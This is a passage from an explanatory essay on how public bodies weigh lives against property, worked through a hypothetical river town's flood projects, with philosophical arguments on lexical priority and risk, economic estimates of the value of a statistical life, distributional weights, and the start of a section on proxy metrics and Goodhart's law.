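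Under that compromise, it matters how the losses are spread. The same $150 million could be the loss of 300 family businesses worth $500,000 each, and some of the owners would lose their livelihoods and perhaps their homes. Their claims might be serious enough to count. The argument about adding up therefore supports putting lives ahead of a large number of small losses, but not lexical priority for lives over all property.

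### Goods with no common measure

Other philosophers object to the comparison itself. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argues that people value things in different ways as well as in different amounts. A price suits commodities, which people use, but people owe each other respect, so pricing a life treats a person as the wrong kind of thing, however high the price. She also doubts that wage studies can use the extra pay for dangerous work to show how much workers value staying alive, because someone who takes such work to support a family may be acting on a duty.

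Joseph Raz gave a test for incommensurability in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose a council finds neither the levee nor the warning system better. If the two were equal, raising the levee's property protection from $150 million to $151 million would make the levee better. If the council still finds neither better, the two were not equal, and Raz calls them incommensurable. He adds that refusing certain exchanges is part of what some goods are, so someone who would give up a friend for money does not have a friendship with that person.

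Incommensurability gives less support to putting life first than it may seem to. A council that cannot compare the levee with the warning system has no basis for saying that the warning system is better. Norcross (1997) makes the same point in *Comparing Harms* about killing one person to cure a vast number of headaches. Most people who reject the killing think it is worse than the headaches. If the two cannot be compared, the killing isn't worse, and either both choices are wrong or both are allowed, depending on the definition of a permissible act. Lexical priority ranks every pair of options, so it conflicts with incommensurability. Raz's point about friendship also applies poorly to public budgets. A person can refuse to sell a friendship, but a council that refuses to choose a flood project has chosen to build none, and people will die in the next flood.

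### How headaches could outweigh a death

Norcross defends consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong according to how good their results are. He argues through a chain of comparisons that enough headaches could be worse than a death. One death is less bad than some very large number of mutilations, which are less bad than a still larger number of some lesser injury, and so on through broken ankles and sprains to mild headaches. If each comparison holds and "better than" is transitive, one death is better than some finite number of headaches. A similar chain could run from a death through lost homes and ruined cars to flooded cellars.

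Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to break the chain somewhere, most likely at the top, by saying that one death is worse than any number of lesser harms. But then one death would be worse than the severe mutilation of everyone alive, which Norcross finds impossible to believe. The alternative is to deny that "better than" carries along the chain. Norcross answers with a runaway trolley whose driver can cause one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. If each of these is better than one of the others and worse than the other, every choice open to the driver is wrong.

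Norcross adds that most people already accept such trades on the roads, since few think the government is morally obliged to impose a national speed limit of 50 miles an hour to save lives.

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, gives a shorter argument based on risk. One death is better than exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death each, because we should expect five of them to die. Exposing them to that risk is also better than giving each of them a moderate headache for a day. So one death is better than five million headaches. The claim about headaches looks reasonable for each individual. At the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $14.20, and many people would pay more than that to get rid of a day-long headache.

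A follower of Scanlon can resist this argument, but only by taking a side in a dispute among Scanlon's followers. Some judge a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. They would deny that five million tiny risks are worse than one certain death, because nobody facing a tiny risk has a strong objection. Others judge a policy by what happens to people afterwards, and would object that about five people will die so that the rest can avoid a headache. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes this as a dilemma, since judging beforehand permits policies that will almost certainly kill a few people for the convenience of many, while judging afterwards seems to rule out ordinary driving.

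### When the deaths are only risks

Flood projects change people's risk of dying, and risk poses the most serious problem for lexical priority. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised the problem in 2006 for moral theories that absolutely forbid certain acts. Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) extended it to any theory that ranks one good above every amount of another.

Suppose the council scores a death as infinitely bad. Any chance of a death, however small, is then an infinite expected loss. All three projects leave some chance that somebody drowns, so they all score minus infinity and tie with one another and with doing nothing. Martin Smith illustrates this in *How to Model Lexical Priority* with a doctor who has three drugs for a fatal disease. Each drug cures the disease, but the chances that the drugs themselves kill the patient are 20 per cent, 1 per cent and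 one in 100 million. The doctor should obviously give the safest drug, but scoring death as infinitely bad makes all three equal.

If the council instead forbade any option that carries a risk of death, it could neither build anything nor leave the river alone, because construction workers sometimes die and so do people in floods. If it let life override property only when a death was certain, the priority would almost never apply, because almost nothing in flood planning is certain.

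A threshold between these extremes makes the answer depend on how the council groups its decisions. Suppose the council ranks a chance of saving a life above any amount of property if that chance is above 10 per cent, and otherwise lets enough property outweigh it. Sirens and a footbridge each have an independent 9 per cent chance of saving someone. If the council considers them separately, it will reject each in favour of a project that protects enough property. But together they have a 17 per cent chance of saving at least one life, so a council that considers them as a package must buy both, whatever the loss of property. Huemer makes the same point with gifts to two struggling artists, either of whom might produce a masterpiece.

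In Jackson and Smith's own case, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can stop them only by shooting them, and may shoot a deliberate killer but never an innocent person. If each skier has an 8 per cent chance of being innocent, and the marksman may shoot only when the chance of hitting an innocent person is below 10 per cent, he may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is about 15 per cent, so he may not shoot both. Judging each shot separately avoids this result, but it allows him to shoot both skiers with two bullets and not with a single bullet that would hit both.

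David Enoch and two co-authors replied that the limit should apply to the risk to each person rather than to the total risk. That would allow courts to operate, since any large court system is nearly certain to punish some innocent people but each innocent person faces only a small risk. Huemer objected that, under a limit of 10 per cent, a soldier at war could not shoot one man who had a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, but could let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people, because no resident had faced more than a 10 per cent risk.

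Huemer would give life a large but finite weight and multiply it by the probability of death. In the river town, this implies an exchange rate between lives and property, though the rate could be far higher than $14.2 million.

### Attempts to keep the priority

In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) argues that the options tie because life is given infinite value, not because it is put first. He gives each outcome two finite numbers, one for the higher good and one for the lower, and averages each separately. If the numbers are deaths prevented and millions of dollars of property damage prevented, the warning system scores (9, 10), the buy-out (6, 60) and the levee (2, 150). The council compares deaths prevented first and picks the warning system.

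The same method gives a strange result if engineers propose a fourth option, a diversion channel through the business district that would prevent 9.01 expected deaths and destroy $500 million of property. The channel scores (9.01, −500) and beats the warning system. Choosing it would leave the council $510 million worse off and prevent only 0.01 more expected deaths, a rate of $51 billion per death prevented.

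Lee-Stronach's solution is to let decision-makers ignore very unlikely possibilities. In his example, an official puts public safety ahead of passengers' enjoyment of speed. Raising a speed limit carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that scores −1,000 for safety. Keeping it carries a 45 per cent chance of an outcome that scores −2. The average safety scores are −1 for raising the limit and −0.9 for keeping it, so the official must keep it however much passengers would enjoy the speed. If the official ignores any possibility that is at least 99 times less likely than the main alternative, the disaster no longer counts and raising the limit becomes the better choice. Lee-Stronach would set the cut-off at whatever level best serves safety when officials follow it as a rule, because officials who consider every remote possibility make slow and inaccurate decisions.

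One drawback is that the official in the example ignores the worst possibility, despite having already calculated that raising the limit was slightly more dangerous. Lee-Stronach also admits that the justification depends on human limits, so a decision-maker who could handle tiny probabilities would face the old problem again.

The cut-off matters even more in the river town. Ignoring chances below one in fifty would remove the diversion channel's advantage if its extra hundredth of a death came from a 1 per cent chance of saving one person. But the warning system's nine prevented deaths might come from lowering the risk to 9,000 residents by 1 in 1,000 each. If the council applies the cut-off to each resident separately, it ignores all 9,000 risks, credits the warning system with no prevented deaths, and builds the levee to protect property. Lee-Stronach accepts that such a theory must specify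 whether it considers risks to particular people or the chance that someone dies.

Another approach keeps a single score but caps the total value of the lesser good. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, defend the priority of life over headaches within ordinary expected utility theory, which ranks options by their average value weighted by probability. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, reject infinite value as untenable and describe bounded value as more promising. In an example from Lee-Stronach's thesis, saving a life is worth 10 units, and curing headaches is worth more as their number grows but never reaches 10, so no number of cured headaches equals a life saved for certain. But a 1 per cent chance of saving a life is worth only 0.1 units, so curing headaches worth 5 units outweighs it.

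The river town could give 10 points for each death prevented and up to 10 for property, with each further $50 million closing half of the remaining gap to 10. The levee then scores 28.75, the buy-out about 66 and the warning system about 91. The diversion channel scores about 80, because it loses nearly 10 points on property and gains only a tenth of a point on deaths. The council gets the sensible answer without ignoring anyone's risk, but only by letting property outweigh a small chance of saving a life, which a strict priority forbids. This scoring also sets no limit on how much property could be sacrificed for whole lives. A scheme that prevented 11 deaths and destroyed every building in town would score about 100 and win.

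A ceiling also makes the value of saving one family's house depend on how many other houses the town saves. Martin Smith objects that this places different values on different people's well-being. The council would also have to decide whether past projects count towards the ceiling. Lee-Stronach describes a donor who has already paid for headache cures and receives another $1,000 to give away. If the earlier cures count, more headache cures are worth almost nothing, and the donor should fund a 1 per cent chance of saving a life. If they don't count, the donor should pay for more headache cures, and could raise the value of any gift by splitting it into instalments. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, finds a more general difficulty. Given modest further assumptions, ranking one good above any amount of another conflicts with the principle that people unaffected by a choice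 can be ignored when comparing its outcomes.

Martin Smith proposes replacing low probability with abnormality as the test for which risks people may ignore. An outcome is abnormal if it would need special explanation. If a sober driver in a sound car had a fatal crash on a short trip, it would need an explanation such as a sudden loss of consciousness or tampered brakes. Smith would therefore let people ignore that risk when they drive to a pharmacy for a friend's headache pills. But if the friend were offered a random pill from a pile of 10 million, of which 10 are poisoned, he would not let anyone ignore the risk, because drawing a poisoned pill needs no more explanation than drawing any other.

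The pill example also shows a flaw in using a probability cut-off. If the cut-off is one in 5 million, the chance of drawing some poisoned pill is too high to ignore, but the chance of drawing any particular one is low enough to ignore. Someone who lists the poisoned pills separately can therefore ignore them all. Smith's version avoids this problem because splitting an outcome into smaller parts does not make the parts abnormal.

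His version also has problems. It forbids handing over a pill to cure a headache even if only one pill in a billion is poisoned. Smith also concedes that an outcome could be abnormal yet quite probable, and he finds it troubling that people could then ignore it. His proposal does little to help with the diversion channel either. A drowning on a floodplain needs no special explanation, so the council could not ignore even a hundredth of a death, and strict priority for lives would again favour destroying the business district.

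### Lost wealth also costs lives

A council that cared only about lives would still have a reason to protect property, because richer people live longer. They can afford safer cars, better food and earlier medical care, and a large property loss leaves them less money for these things. Economists measure this effect as the amount of lost income expected to cause one death.

One way to estimate how large a financial loss leads to one death starts from what people spend on safety. Suppose they spend 10 cents of each extra dollar on reducing risks to their lives, and every $10 million spent this way prevents one expected death. If a rule costs them $100 million, they spend $10 million less on safety, and one more death can be expected. In general, the loss that leads to one death is the value of a statistical life divided by the share of each extra dollar that people spend on safety. James Broughel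 and W. Kip Viscusi used this method in *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (2021) and estimated roughly $100 million per death. In 1999, Viscusi, Randall Lutter and John Morrall had published a much lower estimate of about $15 million, or some $30 million at today's prices. They also counted habits such as smoking and heavy drinking, which are more common among people with lower incomes.

The table adds this effect to the river town's figures by dividing each option's property benefit by the loss that leads to one death.

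| Option | Deaths prevented directly | Total if $100 million costs one life | Total if $30 million costs one life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (levee) | 2 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| B (warning system) | 9 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| C (buy-out) | 6 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Diversion channel | 9.01 | 4.0 | −7.7 |

The warning system prevents the most deaths at either figure. The diversion channel is no longer attractive, and at the lower figure it would cause more deaths than it prevents. A council can therefore reject the channel without valuing property for its own sake.

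This method still uses an exchange rate, because adding one prevented death for every $100 million of property saved ranks the options exactly as valuing each prevented death at $100 million would. For a council that cares only about lives, $100 million is also the most property worth giving up to prevent one death, since giving up more would lead to more than one death elsewhere. If Broughel and Viscusi are right, the practical dispute between life first and ordinary cost-benefit analysis is about rates between $14.2 million and roughly $100 million per death. The river town's choice between the levee and the warning system changes at $20 million, which is within that range.

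The estimates are shaky, however. Ill people earn less, so a simple comparison of rich and poor exaggerates what money does for health. Broughel and Viscusi's method avoids that comparison, but its estimate depends heavily on the share of income that people spend on safety. If that share were 5% rather than 10%, the estimate would double. An average also doesn't show who bears the loss. A $500,000 loss will probably shorten nobody's life if it falls on a national chain of shops, but it might if it is divided among twenty poor families.

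### Spring guns, driverless cars and named victims

Courts and regulators often put life first when protecting a person and protecting property directly conflict. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that thieves kept breaking into. In 1967 they rigged a shotgun to fire at the legs of anyone who opened a bedroom door. Marvin Katko, who had come to take old bottles and jars, lost part of his leg. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a jury's award of $30,000 to him. Owners may not use force that is likely to kill or maim just to protect property, or use a device to do what they could not lawfully do in person.

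A German government ethics commission applied a similar priority to automated cars in 2017. It said that if an accident is unavoidable, the car's software must allow damage to property or animals when that prevents injury to people.

Neither rule shows that life has lexical priority, because an exchange rate usually gives the same answer. No plausible rate would justify maiming a man to protect some jars. At $14.2 million per death, a car should hit a $50,000 parked vehicle to avoid a person whenever the risk of killing that person is above about 1 in 280. The commission's rule and the exchange rate disagree only about smaller risks, and the rule sets no probability threshold. The commission also wanted the state to license automated driving only if it reduced harm overall compared with human drivers. That condition weighs one set of risks against another and allows for some deaths. Germany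 also lets drivers travel without a general speed limit on long stretches of motorway.

People also treat named victims differently from statistical ones. Schelling observed in 1968 that the public would send money for a six-year-old girl who needed an operation to live until Christmas, but would hardly notice if a lower sales tax let hospitals decline and caused a few preventable deaths. Named victims do not always receive more than the official value of a statistical life, however. The 2010 rescue of 33 trapped miners in Chile reportedly cost around $20 million, or about $600,000 a man, which is less than rich countries pay to prevent a statistical death. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, volunteers gave an average of $2.38 to a named African girl and $1.14 to a cause described with statistics. A later replication found no such difference, so the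 size of the effect is uncertain.

Knowing victims' names does not by itself seem to justify treating their deaths differently. Norcross imagines a governor who learns that a few people have survived a disaster in New York. In one version, soldiers record the survivors' names and kill them, and in another the governor drops a hydrogen bomb, so nobody will ever know who they were. The two acts are equally wrong. In another Norcross case, a computer would have spared one of two prisoners at random, but an official unplugs it and both die. One more person is dead than would have been, though no fact determines which of the two the official killed.

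Consent might explain why society accepts deaths from fast roads but not from spring guns, since voters choose the government that sets the speed limit and most of them benefit from quick journeys. Norcross replies that children cannot vote, that many adults do not, and that air pollution from traffic kills people who never use the roads. This is a fair objection if each victim must actually consent. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers a better test, under which a risk to a person is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits that person. Speed limits could pass this test if the people who bear the most danger also share in the benefits. A levee would probably fail it if it protected shops but left the same low-lying street to flood every decade.

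The cases also differ in intention. The Brineys aimed a gun at whoever came in, while a council that builds a levee foresees deaths elsewhere without intending them. Norcross argues that intention could explain an absolute difference only if intending one death were worse than foreseeing everyone's. But a large, finite difference is enough to explain the law on spring guns.

The strongest reason for treating some people differently is that their risk is concentrated. The standard value of a life covers only small risks, so it does not apply to someone trapped on a roof, or to an unnamed household whose street floods badly enough to put it in serious danger. A council could therefore use an ordinary exchange rate between lives and property where risks are small and widely shared, but also set a maximum risk for any resident and spend whatever it can afford to keep everyone below it.

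The accounts should also include the cost of rescues from the start. When the river rises, the town will send boats and helicopters for people it can see, whatever rate it used to choose the project. If each rescue cost $1 million and the warning system avoided 41 more rescues than the levee, the $41 million saved would put the warning system ahead, even at $14.2 million per death.

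## Whose lives and whose property count for how much

Once a council has an exchange rate between lives and dollars, it can give every prevented death the same value and weight every dollar of damage equally. But residents differ in how much they can pay for safety and in how badly a given loss hurts them, so the council has to decide whether its score should reflect either difference.

People with higher incomes will pay more to reduce a risk. In *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, Matthew Adler (2025) shows how large this effect can be by simulating a population with American incomes and survival rates. He divides the population into 25 equal groups by age (20, 30, 40, 50 and 60) and income. Average income after taxes and benefits ranges from about $22,000 a year in the lowest fifth to about $135,000 in the highest. For a 40-year-old, the value of a statistical life is about $3.3 million in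 the lowest fifth and $37 million in the highest.

Textbook cost-benefit analysis adds up what each person would pay. On these figures, cutting the richer person's risk counts for about eleven times as much as cutting the poorer person's risk by the same amount.

Measuring property damage in dollars favours the rich too, though less visibly. A $5,000 repair bill counts the same whether the household can pay it from savings or will miss the rent because of it. Rich people also own more, so a levee round expensive buildings prevents more dollars of damage than one round cheap buildings.

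### One average value for everyone

American agencies avoid the first problem by using one average value for every death prevented. The Department of Transportation, for example, uses $14.2 million. Adler thinks this is partly due to a moral aversion to ranking people by income, and he cites surveys in which the public showed no support for favouring the rich when saving lives.

Using a single average value for everyone can still harm poor people when they pay for their own safety. In Adler's simulation the average value is $9.6 million, so cutting someone's yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth $96. Suppose a rule gives that reduction to the poorest fifth and costs each of them $90 a year through higher prices. The rule passes at the average value, but these people would pay only about $23 for the extra safety, so most of them would rather keep the money.

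Analysts who use the average value count a death at 25 the same as a death at 85, and they still count a dollar of cost or damage equally whoever bears it. Adler, Bradley and colleagues (2023) note in *How to Balance Lives and Livelihoods in a Pandemic* that people commonly regard an early death as a greater loss than a late one. Some analysts therefore adjust for age, though not for who bears the costs. They divide the average value of a statistical life by the average number of years people have left, which gives a little over $300,000 a year in the United States, and multiply the result by the years each person stands to gain. In Adler's simulation, a 20-year-old on a middle income has about 59 years left and a 60-year-old has 23, so saving the younger person would count for about two and a half times as much.

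### Scoring well-being instead of dollars

Adler would score policies with a social welfare function, a rule that scores an outcome from the well-being of each person in it. The analyst first gives every possible life a number on a scale that allows comparisons between people. In the simulation, the score for a year of life is the natural logarithm of that year's income in thousands of dollars, and the score for a life is the sum of the scores for its years. A year on $22,000 gets 3.1 and a year on $135,000 gets 4.9. An extra $1,000 adds about six times as much to the poorer person's score as to the richer one's.

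The analyst then estimates each person's chances of living each possible life under a policy, and combines the results. The utilitarian version adds up everyone's expected lifetime well-being. The prioritarian version gives extra weight to people who are worse off. It converts each life's total, w, with a function that rises less and less steeply, and then adds up the expected values of the converted totals. Adler uses this function:

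g(w) = w^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ), or log w when γ = 1

A higher γ gives more priority to the worse off. No fact about the world determines γ, but Adler offers a way to think about it. Suppose the government takes a dollar from someone in the top fifth and gives it to someone in the middle fifth, but part of it is lost on the way. Under the utilitarian version, the transfer is worthwhile if at least 31 cents arrive. The minimum falls to 23 cents with γ at 1 and to 18 cents with γ at 2.

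Adler compares people by the social value of risk reduction, which is how much the total score rises per unit of reduction in one person's current risk of death. It equals the person's expected score if they survive the year, minus the score of their life if it ended now. In the utilitarian version, this is the numerator of the formula for the value of a statistical life. Adler leaves out the division by the value of an extra dollar, which is smallest for the rich. For 40-year-olds, this reduces the gap between the top and bottom fifths from elevenfold to nearly twofold. The remaining gap reflects the longer and more comfortable life that the richer person has ahead.

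Suppose two people, aged 20 and 60, each gain 3 units of well-being a year and will live to 80 if they survive a present danger. Saving the younger adds 180 units and saving the older adds 60, so saving the younger counts for three times as much in the utilitarian version. The extra weight raises this ratio to 4.8 with γ at 1 and to 9 with γ at 2, because someone who dies at 20 has had far less well-being than someone who dies at 60. Now suppose a second 20-year-old gains 6 units a year. Saving this person counts for twice as much as saving the first 20-year-old in the utilitarian version, the same with γ at 1, and half as much with γ at 2.

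### Age and income in the simulation

The table shows how much the same small reduction in risk counts for different people. Each column sets the value for a 60-year-old in the lowest income fifth to 1. If one average value applied to everyone, every entry would be 1.

| Person | Textbook cost-benefit analysis | Utilitarian | Prioritarian (γ = 1) | Prioritarian (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 20, lowest fifth | 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 12.2 |
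| Age 20, top fifth | 10.5 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Age 40, lowest fifth | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Age 40, top fifth | 25.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Age 60, lowest fifth | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Age 60, top fifth | 12.6 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

In the textbook column, a 20-year-old counts for slightly less than a 60-year-old at the same place in the income scale, despite having decades more life to lose, because young people have little money now. In the lowest fifth of the simulation, a 20-year-old has about $8,300 a year and a 60-year-old about $24,900.

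With γ at 1, income makes almost no difference to how much saving a life counts among people of the same age, which many people would welcome, but age makes a large difference. Anyone who prefers γ at 2 has to accept that saving a poor 20-year-old counts for about 17 times as much as saving a rich 60-year-old.

Adler also calculates the highest charge per person at which a policy is still worthwhile under each method. The next table shows the results for policies that reduce risk by an average of 1 in 100,000 across the population and charge everyone the same amount.

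| Who becomes safer | Textbook | One average value | Utilitarian | Prioritarian (γ = 1) | Prioritarian (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | $96 | $96 | $50 | $65 | $94 |
| Lowest income fifth | $23 | $96 | $36 | $63 | $118 |
| Top income fifth | $270 | $96 | $68 | $66 | $67 |
| 20-year-olds | $55 | $96 | $72 | $118 | $223 |
| 60-year-olds | $64 | $96 | $27 | $24 | $20 |

The highest worthwhile charge for making everyone safer also depends on how the government divides the cost. If people pay in proportion to income instead of equal amounts, that charge rises from $50 to an average of $73 in the utilitarian version, and from $65 to $105 when γ is 1. The textbook and average-value figures don't change, because both methods count only total dollars.

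### Compensation through the tax system

Many economists would let agencies maximise total dollars and leave fairness to the tax system. Adler tests this approach with a policy that cuts everyone's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 and charges everyone $70. After the charge, a 40-year-old in the top fifth by income gains the equivalent of $301, and a 20-year-old in the lowest fifth loses the equivalent of $56. In a population with one person from each of the 25 age and income groups, the gains exceed the losses by $657, but total well-being falls.

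A tax change could compensate the people who lose from the policy. If the government took $275 from that 40-year-old, gave $82 to that 20-year-old and made similar transfers among the other groups, everyone would end up about $26 better off than before the policy. Adler agrees that this package is an improvement, but replies that it also does better on the utilitarian score if the transfers will happen. If they will not, the 20-year-old is still $56 worse off, yet the policy passes textbook cost-benefit analysis anyway. Real taxes also cost something to collect and can discourage work, so the full $657 may not be available to share.

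This reply seems right, since a payment that nobody makes does not compensate anyone. Agencies can apply it by scoring a project together with whatever compensation they can actually arrange.

### Objections to the social welfare function

Economists have long doubted that anyone can compare one person's well-being with another's. The British economist Lionel Robbins argued against such comparisons in 1932, and later economists developed cost-benefit analysis partly to avoid them. Adler answers that people make these comparisons all the time as a matter of common sense. That answer is convincing for a hungry person and a comfortable one, but less so for two people who differ only in what they want.

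Adler's simulation illustrates the difficulty. In one version he splits each group in two and gives one half a stronger dislike of financial risk. To compare the halves, he assumes that they are equally well off at two incomes, $1,000 and $1 million a year. This makes the more cautious half better off at incomes in between. In the utilitarian version, saving a cautious 20-year-old in the lowest fifth counts for 6.1, compared with 2.8 for a less cautious person of the same age, income and life expectancy. The gap comes from the choice of those two incomes, so an official would struggle to justify it to the public.

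Other critics hold that saving any life has equal value, which conflicts with both of Adler's versions. Suppose Ellie and Frank are the same age and have been equally well off so far, but Ellie will have better health from now on. If a town can save only one of them, both versions favour Ellie, however high γ is. So does any rule that follows two principles, that an outcome is better if someone is better off and nobody is worse off, and that it doesn't matter which person has which life. People who find this unfair to Frank, as many disabled people might, have to give up one of these principles. Adler points this out but does not try to refute the belief in equal value, which he leaves outside the scope of his book.

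The prioritarian version can also reject a policy that improves everyone's prospects. Suppose everyone can either have 50 units of lifetime well-being for certain or take an independent gamble with an even chance of 20 or 90 units. The gamble gives each person an expected 55 units, but with γ at 1 it scores the same as a certain 42 units, so the prioritarian version rejects it. Adler prefers the prioritarian version despite this. A defender can say that about half the population will end up with only 20 units, and their better prospects beforehand will be little comfort. The utilitarian version avoids the problem but keeps some of the bias towards people with higher incomes.

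### Children and older people

In draft guidance in 2023, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates goods such as toys and window blinds, proposed valuing children's lives at twice the adult figure in its main estimates. The final guidance, in April 2024, kept the doubling only for sensitivity analysis, in which analysts change an assumption to see whether the answer changes. The doubled figure was $26 million for preventing the death of someone under 18.

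The Commission withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026, citing thin evidence among its reasons in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal. The guidance relied on four surveys of what people said they would pay, including surveys of parents in Milan and Orlando, Florida. Some of the differences between adults and children could have been due to chance. The surveys also asked about cancer, respiratory disease and food poisoning, whereas the Commission deals with dangerous products.

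The Commission also objected that the value of preventing a person's death would halve overnight at 18, and that the same multiple would apply to babies and teenagers. Other federal agencies used one value for all ages, and the Commission thought that courts might strike down rules that relied on an unusual method. It also worried about appearing to inflate benefits to justify rules it already wanted. Viscusi and a fellow economist, Thomas Kniesner, had similarly warned that the Commission could pick whatever multiple made a bad rule look worthwhile.

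The evidence for giving children a different value from adults was thin, but there is also little evidence for giving them the same value. The adult value comes largely from studies of workers' wages, which provide no direct evidence about children. Equal treatment is a moral choice or a convenience, while the surveys at least addressed the relevant question. The worry about inflated benefits is also weaker for a sensitivity analysis, because readers can still see the main estimate.

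Counting years of life partly supports both sides, because doubling is about right for babies but too high for teenagers. The adults in Adler's simulation have about 40 years left on average, so a baby with nearly 80 years ahead would count for about twice as much as the average adult, and a 17-year-old with about 60 years for one and a half times as much. A value that fell gradually with age would avoid the drop at 18. Lisa Robinson of Harvard, who co-wrote the research behind the doubling, asked the Commission why it had rejected more common methods that do this.

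The Commission feared that its guidance could also lead it to neglect products that endanger older people, whose needs Congress has told it to consider. In a 2003 analysis of a plan to reduce air pollution, the EPA used a lower value for people over 65. This "senior discount" caused an outcry, and agencies have avoided such discounts since. A bonus for the young and a discount for the old both make older people's safety count for relatively less, but a bonus makes more safety rules pass, while a discount makes fewer pass. Adler suggests that older Americans' political influence may help to explain why agencies use one value for all ages, though he accepts that some people sincerely believe in equal value.

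### Pandemic closures

Covid-19 made these choices urgent, because most of the people it killed were old and closures cost many younger workers their income. Maddalena Ferranna, J. P. Sevilla and David Bloom compared cost-benefit analysis with both kinds of social welfare function. They used American data to ask how much national income a country should be willing to give up to avoid the health losses of an uncontrolled pandemic.

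Adler and colleagues report that when both the deaths and the costs of closures fell hardest on the poor, the utilitarian version justified a loss of up to 15 per cent of national income. The prioritarian version, with γ at 2, justified a loss of about 11 per cent, and cost-benefit analysis justified a larger loss than either.

More concern for the worse off justifies less spending on saving lives, partly because poor people lose income in a closure. The worst-off people of all are those who die young, and some of them die from other causes, or from Covid-19 despite the closures. They bear the cost of the closures without benefiting. When richer people pay more of that cost, for instance by funding unemployment benefits, the acceptable loss rises under every set of values tested.

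Adler and colleagues then built a more detailed model to compare kinds of closure over two years. The closures reduced contacts by 50 to 90 per cent and began when Covid-19 patients filled either 30 or 70 per cent of intensive-care beds. Closing at 30 per cent scored higher than closing at 70 per cent with both moderate and strong priority for the worse off, and standard money values gave a similar pattern. The choice of method had more effect on how much a country should pay to avoid the pandemic than on which closure policy ranked first.

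The model also suggests that a middling policy was the worst choice for younger and poorer groups. They were worse off on average than under a loose policy, while moving from a middling policy to a strict one made every group better off. Those results depend on strong assumptions, including that the virus fades after two years and that governments never adjust their rules. The model counts deaths and lost income but not lost schooling.

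This model allows for economic growth, so it ranks many older people low in lifetime well-being because they spent their early years in a poorer country. That complicates the case for favouring the young. Ferranna and her co-authors left growth out. The choice to include past growth can therefore determine whether prioritarian scoring favours the young.

### Weights in the river town

Few towns could build such a simulation, and when he wrote his book Adler knew of no government that scored policies directly with a social welfare function. Distributional weights are a simpler substitute. The analyst multiplies each person's gains and losses in dollars by a number that is higher for poorer people, then adds up the results. Adler says suitable weights come close to the utilitarian score when a policy changes each person's position only slightly, but that no weights reproduce the prioritarian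 score he prefers. Britain's Treasury has issued guidance on such weights. The Biden administration endorsed them in 2023 guidance that the Trump administration rescinded in 2025.

With the logarithmic measure of well-being, a household on half the average income gets a weight of 2. Suppose the floodplain households in the river town are on half the average income and own all of the $60 million of property that the buy-out protects. The table gives the scores in millions of dollars, with a weight of 1 for the property that the other two projects protect.

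| Value per death prevented | Floodplain property | A (levee) | B (warning system) | C (buy-out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $14.2 million | Counted once | 178.4 | 137.8 | 145.2 |
| $14.2 million | Counted double | 178.4 | 137.8 | 205.2 |
| $26 million | Counted once | 202 | 244 | 216 |
| $26 million | Counted double | 202 | 244 | 276 |

When every dollar counts equally, the buy-out is not the best option at any fixed exchange rate. When the households' property gets double weight, the buy-out is the best option at any value per death prevented between $7.5 million and about $36.7 million. At $14.2 million, a weight of about 1.55 is enough for it to beat the levee, which corresponds to households with about 64 per cent of the average income. The council would therefore learn more from surveying household incomes than from a better estimate of the value of a statistical life.

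The warning system ranks first if each prevented death is valued at $26 million and every dollar is counted once. But the Commission used that figure only for people under 18, and used $13 million for adults. If the other two projects saved only adults, the warning system would rank first only if at least four of the nine deaths it prevented were children's.

The council should be careful about doubling the value of the households' lives as well as their property. People on half the average income might be willing to pay about half the average amount for safety. A weight of 2 would then raise their value of a statistical life to the $14.2 million average, which the council already uses. Doubling the $14.2 million would count their poverty twice. A weight of 2 may still understate their flood losses, because it fits small losses, and losing a home is a large one.

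The council could also change who pays. The levee would save property owners in the business district $150 million and cost $60 million, so they could pay for it through a special charge and still gain $90 million. The town could then spend its own $60 million on the buy-out or the warning system.

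## Choosing proxy metrics and seeing how they fail

Every score for the river town so far has used the deaths and damage each project would prevent. Nobody can observe these figures, because the town never sees what would have happened without the project. Fatal floods are also rare, so ten years could pass without a death whether or not the sirens work. The council still has to judge each year whether the system is worth running, so it needs proxy metrics, such as the share of households that receive an alert within ten minutes.

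*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives other reasons why a true goal may be unusable. It may take too long to compute, or nobody may be able to put it into words. For example, few people could define a good scientist, so universities look at the impact of a scientist's work. Impact is also hard to measure, so they count citations.

Sometimes an organisation can measure the outcome it cares about but learns little from it. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives the example of a subscription service that can see which customers are still paying at the end of an experiment. Most changes to the service affect the number of paying customers so slightly that only a huge experiment would detect the difference, so the company also looks at how much people use the service.

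### Four ways to lose the link

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when central banks began setting targets for money supply growth. In a passage reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), he recalled that the old statistical relationships broke down most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. He told a conference in Sydney in 1975, as a throwaway joke, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something.

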